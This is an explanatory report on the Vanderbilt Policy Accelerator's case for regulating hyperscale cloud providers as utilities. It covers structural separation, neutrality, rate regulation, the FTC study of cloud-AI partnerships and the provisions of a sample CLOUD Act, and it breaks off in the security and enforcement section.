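# The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's case for regulating cloud computing as a utility

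## Cloud computing, utility law and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator

Cloud computing means renting storage and processing power over the internet from a provider's data centres instead of buying computers. Most firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) rent computing power this way. Three American providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, known in the industry as hyperscalers, take about two-thirds of cloud revenue. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA), a policy centre at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, argues that AI developers cannot do without this infrastructure, and that US law should treat its owners much as it has treated railways, telephone networks and banks.

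### The centre and its authors

Vanderbilt University announced the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator on 28 February 2023. The centre is based in the law school and was announced with six million dollars in funding. Its first project, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Announces Creation of The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*, aimed to revive regulation in transport, communications, energy, banking and technology. The founders call the rules for such industries the law of networks, platforms and utilities, or NPU law.

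The year before, Ganesh Sitaraman, the law professor who directs VPA, had published the first casebook on NPU law in 25 years, with Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's profile *Ganesh Sitaraman* lists three jobs with Senator Elizabeth Warren, including one as her Senate counsel. Tejas Narechania, Sitaraman's co-author on the founding article, teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley, and has a first degree in electrical engineering and computer science. According to Equitable Growth's *Tejas Narechania*, Narechania has advised the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, on network neutrality, the principle that internet carriers should treat all traffic alike. Asad Ramzanali, who wrote the centre's detailed plan for the cloud, directs its work on AI and technology policy. Vanderbilt Law School's *Asad Ramzanali*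 lists earlier jobs in corporate strategy at the software company Intuit, then in the office of a Silicon Valley congresswoman, and then in the Biden White House as chief of staff of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

VPA campaigns as well as publishes. In the autumn of 2023 its staff briefed officials at the White House, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*. Its authors speak for themselves, however, so "VPA's case" is shorthand for what a handful of people have argued under its name. Ramzanali told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the views in his testimony were personal and not the centre's (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

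The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA) released the founding article, Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 10 October 2023, and the *Yale Law & Policy Review* published it the following year. A short companion, Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also appeared on 10 October 2023. Four more works followed, according to the dates in VPA's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*: *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (September 2024), Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025), *AI Neutrality* (January 2026) and *After the AI Crash* (March 2026). Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2025) ran in the winter 2026 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. The most recent piece, Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying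 Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), is dated 2 December 2026.

### What a cloud provider sells

Narechania and Sitaraman describe the AI supply chain as a stack of four layers, a picture they borrowed from technology investors. Chips, the processors that do the arithmetic, are at the bottom. The next layer is cloud computing, the buildings full of chips, storage and cabling that customers reach over a network. The third is models, the statistical systems that developers train on large amounts of data, and the top layer is applications, the products people use. In 2023, for example, ChatGPT was an application that used a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company made.

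A vertically integrated company owns several layers of the same supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. A start-up that trains a model on Google's cloud is therefore both Google's customer and its competitor. Most of VPA's argument is based on this dual relationship.

AWS launched the modern cloud business in 2006. Google followed in 2008 and Microsoft in 2010. What they sell comes in three broad types, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defined in 2011:

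- Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented hardware: processing, storage and networks, on which customers install whatever software they like.
- Platform as a service (PaaS) adds the provider's programming languages, libraries and tools, so that customers can build software without managing the machines underneath.
- Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished program that runs on the provider's computers. Google Docs is an example.

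Narechania and Sitaraman concentrate on the rented hardware, which AI developers depend on most. Ramzanali concedes that the boundary between the first two types "has long been blurry", and each provider now offers hundreds of products, from bare storage to databases and tools for training AI. This is a bigger problem for someone drafting a law than for a market analyst, because a rule about infrastructure has to define where infrastructure stops.

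Renting suits AI developers mainly because owning costs so much. In 2023 a system of eight Nvidia A100 chips sold for about $200,000, and Meta used about $25 million worth of them to train a single model, LLaMA-65B. The chips also need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Narechania and Sitaraman quote a report by the majority staff of the House antitrust subcommittee in which the cost of building a cloud is described as "bigger than building a cellular network". Those prices are now old, and the sums have grown. Ramzanali gave the House subcommittee an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that companies will put $5 trillion into data centres and chips between 2026 and 2030. A developer who rents can take a large block of chips for a training run and return it afterwards. Once the model is on sale, the developer can rent more capacity for inference, the work of answering users' requests,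 as demand rises.

Not everyone rents from the big three. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and smaller specialists known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, also rent out AI chips. How much these alternatives weaken the hyperscalers' hold is disputed.

The comparison between computing and utilities is older than the cloud industry. In 1961 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility", as the telephone system was. Narechania and Sitaraman quote the remark in a footnote. It should not carry much weight as a precedent, because "utility" has two meanings. One is a service available on demand, which customers buy by the hour or the unit as they buy electricity, and cloud providers have offered that since 2006. The other is a legal status that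 carries duties, and no US statute has given cloud providers that status.

### The tools of utility law

According to Sitaraman and Narechania, utility law suits businesses that provide a service customers need as an input to something else. These businesses take a great deal of capital to build, and growth lowers their costs or makes their network more valuable. Their owners can often decide which customers prosper, and American legislators have dealt with that power in several ways.

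The bluntest rule is structural separation, which bars a firm from owning certain other lines of business. Around 1900, several railways owned coal mines, and independent mines had to ship over the same tracks. A railway could favour its own coal by charging rivals more or by leaving them short of wagons. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress barred railways from carrying across state lines any goods, except timber, that they had produced or owned. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar rule for the cloud, under which a provider would sell compute, the processing capacity that AI runs on, and leave models and applications to others.

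VPA favors separation because it is easy to enforce. Officials only have to check whether a company is in a forbidden business, not how it treats each customer. The rule was harder to apply to railways. In 1909, in *United States v. Delaware & Hudson*, the Supreme Court read the Hepburn Act to let a railway carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned. In 1911, the Court narrowed that exception to exclude railways that ran such a company as a mere department. A separation rule for cloud computing would immediately raise the same question of which ownership ties count. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a rule that covered only outright ownership would miss some of the relationships that concern VPA most.

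Nondiscrimination, or neutrality, lets the firm keep all its businesses but requires it to give similarly placed customers the same access, prices and quality of service. The classic statute is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which Congress passed after years of complaints about railways giving secret rebates to large shippers. It required railways to publish their rates, called tariffs, file them with the new Interstate Commerce Commission, and charge the published rates. Without published rates, an oil refiner would have struggled to challenge a rebate to Standard Oil because it would not have known what Standard Oil paid. Secret rebates continued, so Congress strengthened the ban in 1903.

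Narechania and Sitaraman think neutrality may be only second best where a firm competes with its own customers. To enforce it, a regulator has to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from businesses that are afraid to annoy a supplier they cannot replace. Even if a cloud provider charges its own model developers the same high posted price as everyone else, its own payment stays within the company, while outside developers lose the money. Separating the cloud business from model development removes that problem, but a provider with no models of its own can still overcharge or favour some customers over others, so neutrality and separation often go together.

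They also often come with rate regulation, the setting or capping of prices by a public authority. The 1887 Act said that railway rates must be reasonable, but the Supreme Court held in 1897 that the Commission had no power to fix them, and it was the Hepburn Act that let the Commission set maximum rates. Regulators of electricity, gas and water came to use a standard formula:

*revenue requirement = operating costs + (allowed return × capital base)*

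Operating costs cover power, staff, repairs and each year's depreciation of the equipment. The capital base is the money investors have put into the plant and not yet recovered through depreciation. The allowed return is the percentage the regulator lets them earn on that base. The price is the revenue requirement divided by expected sales.

A hypothetical data centre costs $60 million a year to run and has a capital base of $400 million, on which the allowed return is 8%. Its operator expects to sell 40 million chip-hours in the year. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

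*$60m + (8% × $400m) = $92m*

*$92m ÷ 40m chip-hours = $2.30 per chip-hour*

Each number is open to argument. Raising the allowed return to 10% would bring the price to $2.50. Keeping the return at 8% but selling only 30 million chip-hours would bring it to about $3.07, so in this made-up case overestimating demand raises the price more than allowing a generous return. The regulator also has to decide which investments belong in the capital base, because a firm that earns 8% on every approved dollar has a reason to build more than its customers need. How quickly to write off AI chips is also a difficult question. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate regulation in their list of tools, but Ramzanali did not name it in the six recommendations made in 2025.

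Interoperability rules make it easier for customers to leave a provider. Telephone subscribers in the United States once lost their number if they changed companies, and many stayed to avoid having to tell everyone a new one. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to let departing customers keep their numbers, so rivals had to work together on a common system for routing calls. The cloud equivalent might be a shared technical interface that lets a developer train a model with one provider and run it with another.

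The analogy is limited because a cloud customer may have to move enormous files and rewrite software that relies on one provider's tools, whereas a telephone number is only ten digits long. Ramzanali treats the time needed to transfer large datasets as a technical limit, separate from the fees providers charge for taking data out. Ramzanali told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (July 2026) that the lessons of telecoms history were "far from perfect analogs" for AI, but that they supplied some precedents.

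Sitaraman and Narechania also propose licensing and a public option for cloud computing. Licensing could require cloud providers to check who their customers are, as banks must. Under the public option, the government would run its own computing capacity alongside the private providers, much as the Postal Service competes with private parcel carriers.

### Rules in advance and suits after harm

US antitrust law already lets the Justice Department, the FTC or an injured business sue a company for abusing its market power, and a court decides whether that company broke the law on the facts of the case. The agencies can also sue to stop a merger before it happens, but for a firm that is already dominant, antitrust mostly works case by case and after the event. Utility rules bind every firm in the industry from the day they take effect, and nobody has to prove that a particular customer suffered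 harm.

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that litigation would be too slow in the cloud. Cases take years, and in that time customers become harder to move and rivals give up. The agencies can bring only a limited number of suits, and a private company may not want to sue the provider that hosts its product.

Antitrust law has also become less favorable to plaintiffs. The case closest to the cloud is *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. AT&T sold wholesale internet lines to smaller internet providers and competed with them for households. The smaller firms alleged a price squeeze, in which AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own subscribers so little, that they could not make a profit. The Court rejected the claim because antitrust law did not oblige AT&T to sell them wholesale lines at all. An independent model developer that buys computing from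 a hyperscaler and competes with it is in a similar position, which helps explain why VPA's authors doubt that a lawsuit would help. A duty to serve all customers, combined with a regulated price, would address the squeeze directly.

Advance rules also have drawbacks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation", in which firms may try things without prior approval, with legal remedies if harm follows. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court worried that requiring a company to share its network gives both the company and its rivals less reason to build one. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that open networks encourage invention by the businesses that run on them, and they point to the growth of internet services under rules that kept carriers neutral. They also accept, in a footnote, that a poorly targeted rule can keep newcomers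 out, and that advance regulation makes sense only where its benefits outweigh such drawbacks.

Their article leaves open who should make the rules, which it says could come from new statutes, agency regulations under existing law or judge-made common law. Ramzanali and Lenhart, by contrast, want Congress to create a new expert agency for AI and related markets, whose work would include competition, safety testing and data protection.

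## Why VPA says the cloud market is failing

Utility rules are hard to justify in a market where customers can easily go elsewhere. Ramzanali argues that cloud customers can't, because of five features of the market: concentration, vertical integration, conglomerate effects, opaque pricing and high switching costs. Each feature makes the others worse. For example, Amazon's stake in a model developer would worry rival developers much less if they had ten large clouds to choose from, and three providers would have little power over customers who could leave easily.

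### Concentration

Ramzanali says the hyperscalers together receive two-thirds of spending on rented infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds. They also run about 60% of the world's AI data centres. A newcomer needs scarce chips, power and water, and large operators build data centres more cheaply per unit than small ones. The incumbents therefore keep profit margins that competition would normally erode, as Britain's telecoms regulator found. Their parent companies can spend these profits on AI. AWS earned about 60% of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025.

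According to Ramzanali's figures, the top three American broadband companies have 68% of their market, the top three airlines 63% and the top three commercial banks 35%. The airline figure complicates the case for utility regulation, because it shows that concentration alone doesn't make an industry a utility. Congress voted to deregulate air fares in 1978 and has left them to the market since.

The market shares in Ramzanali's chart are also a year older than labeled. The chart gives Amazon 31%, Microsoft 24% and Alphabet, Google's parent company, 11% for the last quarter of 2024, but these figures come from *Cloud Market Gets its Mojo Back* (2024), a release by the market analyst Synergy Research Group on the last quarter of 2023. Synergy's *Cloud Market Jumped to $330 billion in 2024* (2025) gives the figures for the end of 2024, and *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the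 latest ones.

| Quarter | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2023, as first published | 31% | 24% | 11% | 67% (rounded) |
| Q4 2024 | 30% | 21% | 12% | 63% |
| Q3 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

Much of the apparent fall since 2023 probably comes from an accounting change. A footnote to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* mentions a new treatment of Microsoft. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives a joint share of 61% for the third quarter of 2023, while the figure first published for the fourth quarter was 67%. In the newer figures, the share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025 and returned to 61% in 2026.

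The figure of two-thirds was therefore probably too high when Ramzanali wrote it. Three-fifths supports much the same argument, but because that share has been steady, it does not support a claim that the market is becoming more concentrated. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, and about $102 billion of it went to the three hyperscalers.

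Ramzanali's $600 billion figure for the cloud market includes finished software and other services that the share figures leave out. Synergy put the narrower market at $270 billion in 2023.

### Vertical integration

Amazon rents computing power to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and owns part of the company. It resells Claude to AWS customers, has reportedly used it in the Alexa voice assistant, and sells its own competing Nova models. Google also supplies computing power to Anthropic, invests in it, and competes with it through Gemini. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest early backer and builds its own MAI models.

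Ramzanali worries that a company with all these roles will not treat its customers alike. It could leave an unaffiliated developer waiting for chips while a partner gets them at a discount. It could also use what it learns as a supplier to build a competing product.

The best evidence on this comes from an FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to hand over agreements, strategy documents and analyses of competition. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

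Staff did not collect evidence from rival developers or other cloud customers, and they blacked out or anonymised much of what they quoted, so readers often cannot tell which partnership a finding describes. They took no view on whether anyone had broken the law. Ferguson (2025) dissented in part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

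All three partnerships gave the cloud company significant equity or profit rights and a share of revenue. Press reports put the cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits at $92 billion. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares, but the FTC staff found that cloud companies had other ways to influence the developers. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024.

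The developers in turn promised to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which staff called "circular spending". Public reports put Anthropic's early commitments at at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. Documents from several companies treated investments and cloud contracts as linked, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled them. One list of reasons for a partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment. According to another document, the risk was small because the cloud company could resell the capacity or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

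The exclusivity terms varied. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and built a supercomputer for OpenAI's sole use. At least one subtler term required a developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own service first or keep a better version there to attract customers.

Ramzanali cites the study to claim that hyperscalers gave preferential prices to business partners, especially developers they had invested in. Staff more cautiously found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, and Google was publicly offering about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment. Because staff hadn't asked what other large customers negotiated in private, they could not say whether the partners got a better deal than an unaffiliated developer of the same size.

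The evidence on rationing has a similar gap. It is good evidence that chips were scarce, but weaker evidence that ownership caused the harm. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding chips and taking a disproportionate share of the scarce supply. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips in short bursts and "can't commit to long term deals". Ramzanali describes a hyperscaler giving a start-up lower priority to serve a large AI partner. The FTC staff wrote only that the partnerships' needs "may have, at times," made it difficult to supply others, and that they did not know whether the shortage had continued. A cloud company that preferred long contracts would turn away the same start-ups even if it owned no part of any developer.

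The findings on information are stronger because they concern things a supplier would not normally learn. One cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends. Another planned to train its own models on a partner's outputs. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model became competitive.

### The partnerships in 2026

By the FTC's count, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion across the three partnerships by January 2025. The sums are now far larger. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026 and went public on 19 November. US companies must file this document before selling shares to the public. Amazon was expected to hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally carry no votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). *Amazon and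 Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued the two holdings at more than $300 billion.

An investor without votes may still have leverage. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Rijo also reports a 12% cap on Amazon's stake, but it is unclear how that fits with the projected 14.7%.

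Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver that capacity. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), the Amazon commitment runs to April 2036, and Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised AWS. Most of the committed money has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors, so "circular spending" no longer describes most of it.

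Anthropic also has suppliers other than the three hyperscalers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the two totals count the same kind of obligation, the hyperscalers account for about a third of the commitments.

OpenAI has also spread its cloud spending across providers. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs, and within a week OpenAI announced a $38 billion contract with AWS.

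In August 2025 Ramzanali checked which models each hyperscaler offered natively, meaning inside its own AI service without separate deployment. GPT-5 was native only to Azure, Claude to AWS and Google Cloud, and Gemini to Google Cloud. Each of these leading models was native only to clouds whose owner had a financial stake in its developer. This is one of Ramzanali's best illustrations, but it became weaker in November 2025, when Microsoft announced that it would offer Claude too, which put the model on all three clouds.

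A business that wants Claude therefore no longer has to avoid Azure, so the argument that hyperscalers capture customers with exclusive models is much weaker in this case. Access to the model was still linked to ownership, however, because Microsoft agreed at the same time to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Wider distribution has also made Anthropic more dependent on cloud companies for sales. According to EconoTimes, cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The companies that run these marketplaces also rent Anthropic its computers and sell their own models alongside Anthropic's.

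As shareholders and suppliers, Amazon and Google gain when Anthropic does well, so they have less reason to sabotage it than if they were only its competitors. Developers in which no hyperscaler has invested have the most to fear. The FTC study contains little direct evidence about these developers because staff didn't send orders to any of them.

### Conglomerate effects

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also own large businesses outside AI, from supermarkets to video games, which provide their clouds with money and big, reliable customers. Ramzanali worries that a conglomerate can use customers' need for one product to sell them a cloud they might not have chosen. Amazon reportedly refused to carry the HBO Max streaming service on its Fire TV devices unless the service's owner, WarnerMedia, extended its AWS contract. Microsoft steers users of its office software towards Azure and makes its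 products harder to use on other clouds.

A cloud provider can also see which of its customers' products are growing. Companies have long complained that AWS copies successful software that runs on its servers, and merchants have made similar complaints about Amazon's shopping site.

This part of the diagnosis has the weakest evidence. The HBO Max story is a single reported case, and the copying claims come largely from aggrieved companies. Common ownership can also help customers, because a firm that sells two products people use together has a reason to keep both cheap. Microsoft's licensing terms are the most useful example because they are written down and a regulator could compare what a customer pays on Azure and on other clouds.

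### Opaque pricing

Cloud providers publish prices, but large customers rarely pay them. Many negotiate a committed-spend discount, which is a lower rate in return for promising to spend a set amount. The terms are private, so customers struggle to compare providers or to know whether their competitors pay less.

The discounts can also shut out a rival that is cheaper. Take a hypothetical customer whose computing would cost $10 million a year at list prices. Its provider gives 10% off everything if the customer buys all of it there, so the bill is $9 million. A smaller cloud wants to win a fifth of the work, worth $2 million at list prices. If the customer accepts, it loses the discount and pays its old provider $8 million for the rest. The newcomer has to charge less than $1 million to make the move worthwhile:

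*$9m − $8m = $1m*

A 10% discount from the large provider has forced the small one to offer 50%. A contract like Anthropic's, which makes the customer pay for unused capacity, is even harder to compete with, because the customer saves nothing by moving work elsewhere until it has used what it promised to buy.

Start-ups, students and researchers often get free computing allowances called cloud credits. Ramzanali quotes the French competition authority, which says credits reach customers "at a time when they are making long-term structural choices". A start-up builds its software around the free service and begins paying when switching would be expensive. Small providers cannot afford to give away as much. Credits also let people start companies they could not otherwise afford, so the objection is strongest where customers must promise to use no other cloud in return.

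### High switching costs

A customer that changes clouds has to move its files, rewrite software, retrain staff and reconnect products from other suppliers. The provider it leaves may also charge an egress fee for the data it takes out. The cost of moving data doesn't easily explain these fees on its own, since hyperscalers charge no separate fee for bringing data in. Some hyperscalers have announced that they are phasing out egress fees, but Ramzanali expects limited benefit while other obstacles remain, such as higher Microsoft Office licensing costs for customers who move data out of Azure.

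Customers can also avoid depending on one provider by using several clouds at once, and many do. Shared tools such as Kubernetes, which is free software for running programs across many machines, make this easier. But no customer can yet move work freely between clouds, because large transfers are slow and providers' new products vary in how compatible they are with other clouds.

Chips also make it harder for AI developers to switch clouds. The FTC staff noted that Amazon's and Google's own AI chips were available only through their clouds, so a developer that built on them would have to change chips to change providers. Software for Amazon's chips does not work on Nvidia's, and vice versa. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

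OpenAI and Anthropic now buy from several hyperscalers, so these costs don't lock in every customer. Both companies can pay engineers to adapt their software and can bargain over contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. A start-up with ten employees can do neither, and changing clouds may take most of its engineering time for a year.

### Two security risks

Ramzanali adds two national security concerns. The first is that much of American life depends on a few providers. Nearly all of the 500 largest US companies use the cloud, as do hospitals, banks, energy and water systems, and the Defense Department. In 2019 the journalist Kashmir Hill tried to live without Amazon, including every website that ran on AWS, and found it impossible. A council of US financial regulators has described banks' reliance on the hyperscalers as a potential risk to financial stability.

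The grounded flights of July 2024 are one of Ramzanali's weaker examples of failure, because they resulted mainly from a faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike that crashed Windows computers whether or not they were in a cloud. A better example came just after the paper was published, on 20 October 2025, when a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services around the world for hours.

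The security record also includes attacks and poor oversight. Russian hackers who broke into US government networks through SolarWinds software exploited weaknesses in Azure to get deeper into them. ProPublica found in 2025 that Microsoft had for years used staff in China to support cloud systems for US agencies, including the Defense Department.

Ramzanali accepts that a large cloud may be more secure than the systems most organisations would build. Moving to one may mean fewer failures, but each failure affects more people at once, and attackers have more reason to target the provider. Separating clouds from AI models would not change that, because the same three companies would still run the machines.

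The other concern is competition with China. Ramzanali reasons that because most American developers rent their computing power, a cloud market that works badly will slow American AI. China also treats cloud computing as strategic, and promotes its providers abroad through its Digital Silk Road programme. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that an attack on an American data centre would probably be an act of war.

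That shows how much the infrastructure matters, but not that more competition would improve it. Ramzanali does not estimate how much the five market failures have slowed American developers, whose access to computing power has grown every year.

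## The duties and prohibitions VPA proposes

The 2024 article ranks the tools of utility law and suggests where each might apply in the AI stack. Ramzanali's 2025 paper turns several of them into a sample bill for the cloud, with definitions, deadlines and penalties.

### The order of preference

Narechania and Sitaraman put structural separation first, mainly because officials can enforce it by looking at what a company owns. They also expect providers to improve their cloud services more once they have nothing else to sell. They are less certain about separating chips from cloud services, and would let one company own both if regulators found that they worked better together. The separation would then apply between those two layers and the ones above them.

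The next duty is nondiscrimination, which could complement separation or serve as a second-best substitute for it. It needs a rule on prices, since a provider could otherwise accept every customer but charge an unwelcome one a prohibitive amount. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest public, uniform prices for the cloud. They treat rate regulation as a possible addition but do not work out how to set rates for computing.

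The last two proposals are interoperability rules and a public cloud option. The public option could supplement separation and neutrality or replace them. Ramzanali left the public option out of the sample bill, which otherwise follows the article's order closely.

### Which companies the bill covers

The sample bill, which Ramzanali calls the Competitive and Secure CLOUD Act, applies to any company that offers infrastructure or platforms as a service, and to anyone who owns, controls or has a "beneficial interest" in such a company. Control starts at 25% of the shares, profits, assets or board seats. A beneficial interest, which has no minimum size, means access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions.

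The bill has no size threshold, so neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda would have the same duties as AWS. Ramzanali argues that small businesses play no meaningful part in this market and that newcomers should meet the same standards as incumbents.

Private clouds, which companies run only for their own use, are exempt. Otherwise the law would cover every company that runs its own servers. Ramzanali concedes that the exemption allows some vertical integration, because a developer such as Meta can still train models in its own data centres. A hyperscaler could also become exempt by no longer renting to outsiders, though that would be an unattractive option.

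### Separation, applied to Amazon

Section 101 would give covered providers 12 months from enactment to leave the AI model, AI application and software-as-a-service businesses. After that, they could not own, control or have a beneficial interest in a business that develops, sells or uses any of these products. Nobody could work for both a covered provider and such a business, whether as a director, employee or contractor. A provider could still use AI solely to improve its own operations, such as data centre cooling, as long as it did not offer that AI to customers.

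The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have six months to publish a description of common infrastructure and platform products. The 12-month deadline would apply even if NIST was late. Ramzanali keeps infrastructure and platforms together because separating them is not feasible today.

AWS sells both, so AWS and its owner, Amazon, are covered providers. Amazon could not comply just by selling off its Nova models and the Alexa assistant, because the ban extends to any business that "utilizes" an AI model, and Amazon's shopping site does. Amazon might argue that AI in its warehouses only improves its operations, but it could hardly make that argument about an assistant that talks to shoppers. Its practical choice would be to spin off AWS.

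Ramzanali argues that shareholders could gain from separating AWS from Amazon. They would own shares in both companies, and investors have suggested for years that the parts would be worth more separately. Retailers that dislike paying a competitor might also become AWS customers. However, the rest of Amazon would lose its main source of profit.

The bill is less clear about Amazon's stake in Anthropic, which is below the 25% threshold and generally carries no votes. However, the test for a beneficial interest also covers access to sensitive information, such as the revenue trends that the FTC study found one cloud company had seen. If Amazon has similar access to Anthropic's affairs, it would have to give up either that access or the shares, though a wholly passive investment might be allowed.

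Section 101 also appears to bar AWS from reselling Claude, because it covers any line of business that "sells or otherwise makes available" an AI model. Anthropic could still rent computers from AWS, but it would have to find another way to reach customers who now buy Claude through the AWS marketplace. To keep such sales legal, drafters would need to add an exception.

Microsoft's Azure and Office businesses would need separate owners even if the company gave up AI, because much of the Office business is software as a service.

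### Neutrality

Section 102 prohibits providers from discriminating among "similarly situated" users in access, price or quality of service. The duty covers users that a provider owns, has invested in or partners with, and it has no 12-month delay. Ramzanali adds a list of banned practices so that regulators would not have to prove discrimination each time.

The proposal would ban all volume discounts, including committed-spend discounts, even if the provider offered them to everyone. It would also ban cloud credits, free trials and egress fees. Customers could still commit to buying a certain amount, but providers could not offer a lower price in return. Providers could not bundle cloud services with unrelated products or give affiliates priority when chips are scarce. They could use private information about a customer's cloud use only to run and improve their cloud services, so AWS could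 not study a customer's growth in order to copy its product.

Each provider would also have to publish all its prices, its reasons for refusing service and its policies on quality, including who gets priority in a shortage. An unaffiliated lab could then compare its treatment with the published terms.

The bill does not define "similarly situated". A court would have to decide whether a lab that rents 50,000 chips for three years is in the same position as a hospital that rents ten for a weekend. The bill also does not specify how providers should ration scarce chips, so they could use a queue or raise the price until demand fell.

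### What neutral prices leave open

The bill requires uniform published prices but sets no rates, except that data transfer and interoperability must be free. Suppose a provider spends $1.20 to supply a chip-hour, then charges an affiliated AI lab $1.40 and a rival lab $2.00. The bill would require the same price for both labs but would not set that price.

Section 102 would require the provider to charge both labs the same price if they are similarly situated. The provider could comply by lowering the rival's price to $1.40 or by charging both labs $2.40.

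| Per chip-hour | Affiliated lab | Rival lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price before the law | $1.40 | $2.00 |
| A lawful price under section 102 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Expense if the provider owns the affiliated lab | $1.20 | $2.40 |

Suppose each lab uses 10 million chip-hours a year. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the rival's bill rises from $20 million to $24 million, so neutrality leaves it worse off. The affiliated lab also pays $24 million, but if the provider owns the lab, this is an internal transfer. The group spends only the $12 million it costs to supply the chips, so its lab can undercut the rival.

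The advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because each hour the affiliated lab uses is one the provider could have sold to another customer for $2.40.

Separation would end the internal transfers, but it wouldn't make computing cheaper. The bill relies on competition to do that, and if all three hyperscalers charge about $2.40, a customer gains little from being free to leave. A regulator with the power to set rates could cap the price using the cost formula from electricity regulation, but the bill gives no agency that power.

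### Moving data and mixing clouds

Section 103 has separate rules for customers who want to leave a cloud and those who want to use several together. Ramzanali calls the first case "portability." A customer who leaves may move terabytes or petabytes of data and spend weeks or months rewriting software. The provider would have to send the data, without undue delay or charge, to the customer or directly to another cloud. This includes data the provider generated about the customer's activity, but the provider could withhold details of its own products, such as internal documentation.

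"Interoperability" covers smaller and more regular transfers. In Ramzanali's example, a life-science company that uses AWS could analyse its business data on Azure, train a genomics model on CoreWeave, where chips are cheaper, and run the model on Google Cloud. Providers would have to build the connections at their own expense.

Cloud providers would have to connect only the types of product on a list that NIST would publish each year. NIST would choose the types that customers use most and that engineers can feasibly link, and would normally require open-source standards. How much freedom customers gained would depend on NIST's choices. A list limited to basic storage would help them far less than one that included tools for training AI, which are harder to standardise.

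### Security and enforcement

The security half of the bill is less radical. Within 30 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to designate cloud computing as a critical infrastructure sector, adding it to the 16 that exist now. The designation would improve the sharing of information about threats and help the government keep track of important data centres, but it would not impose new security standards on providers.

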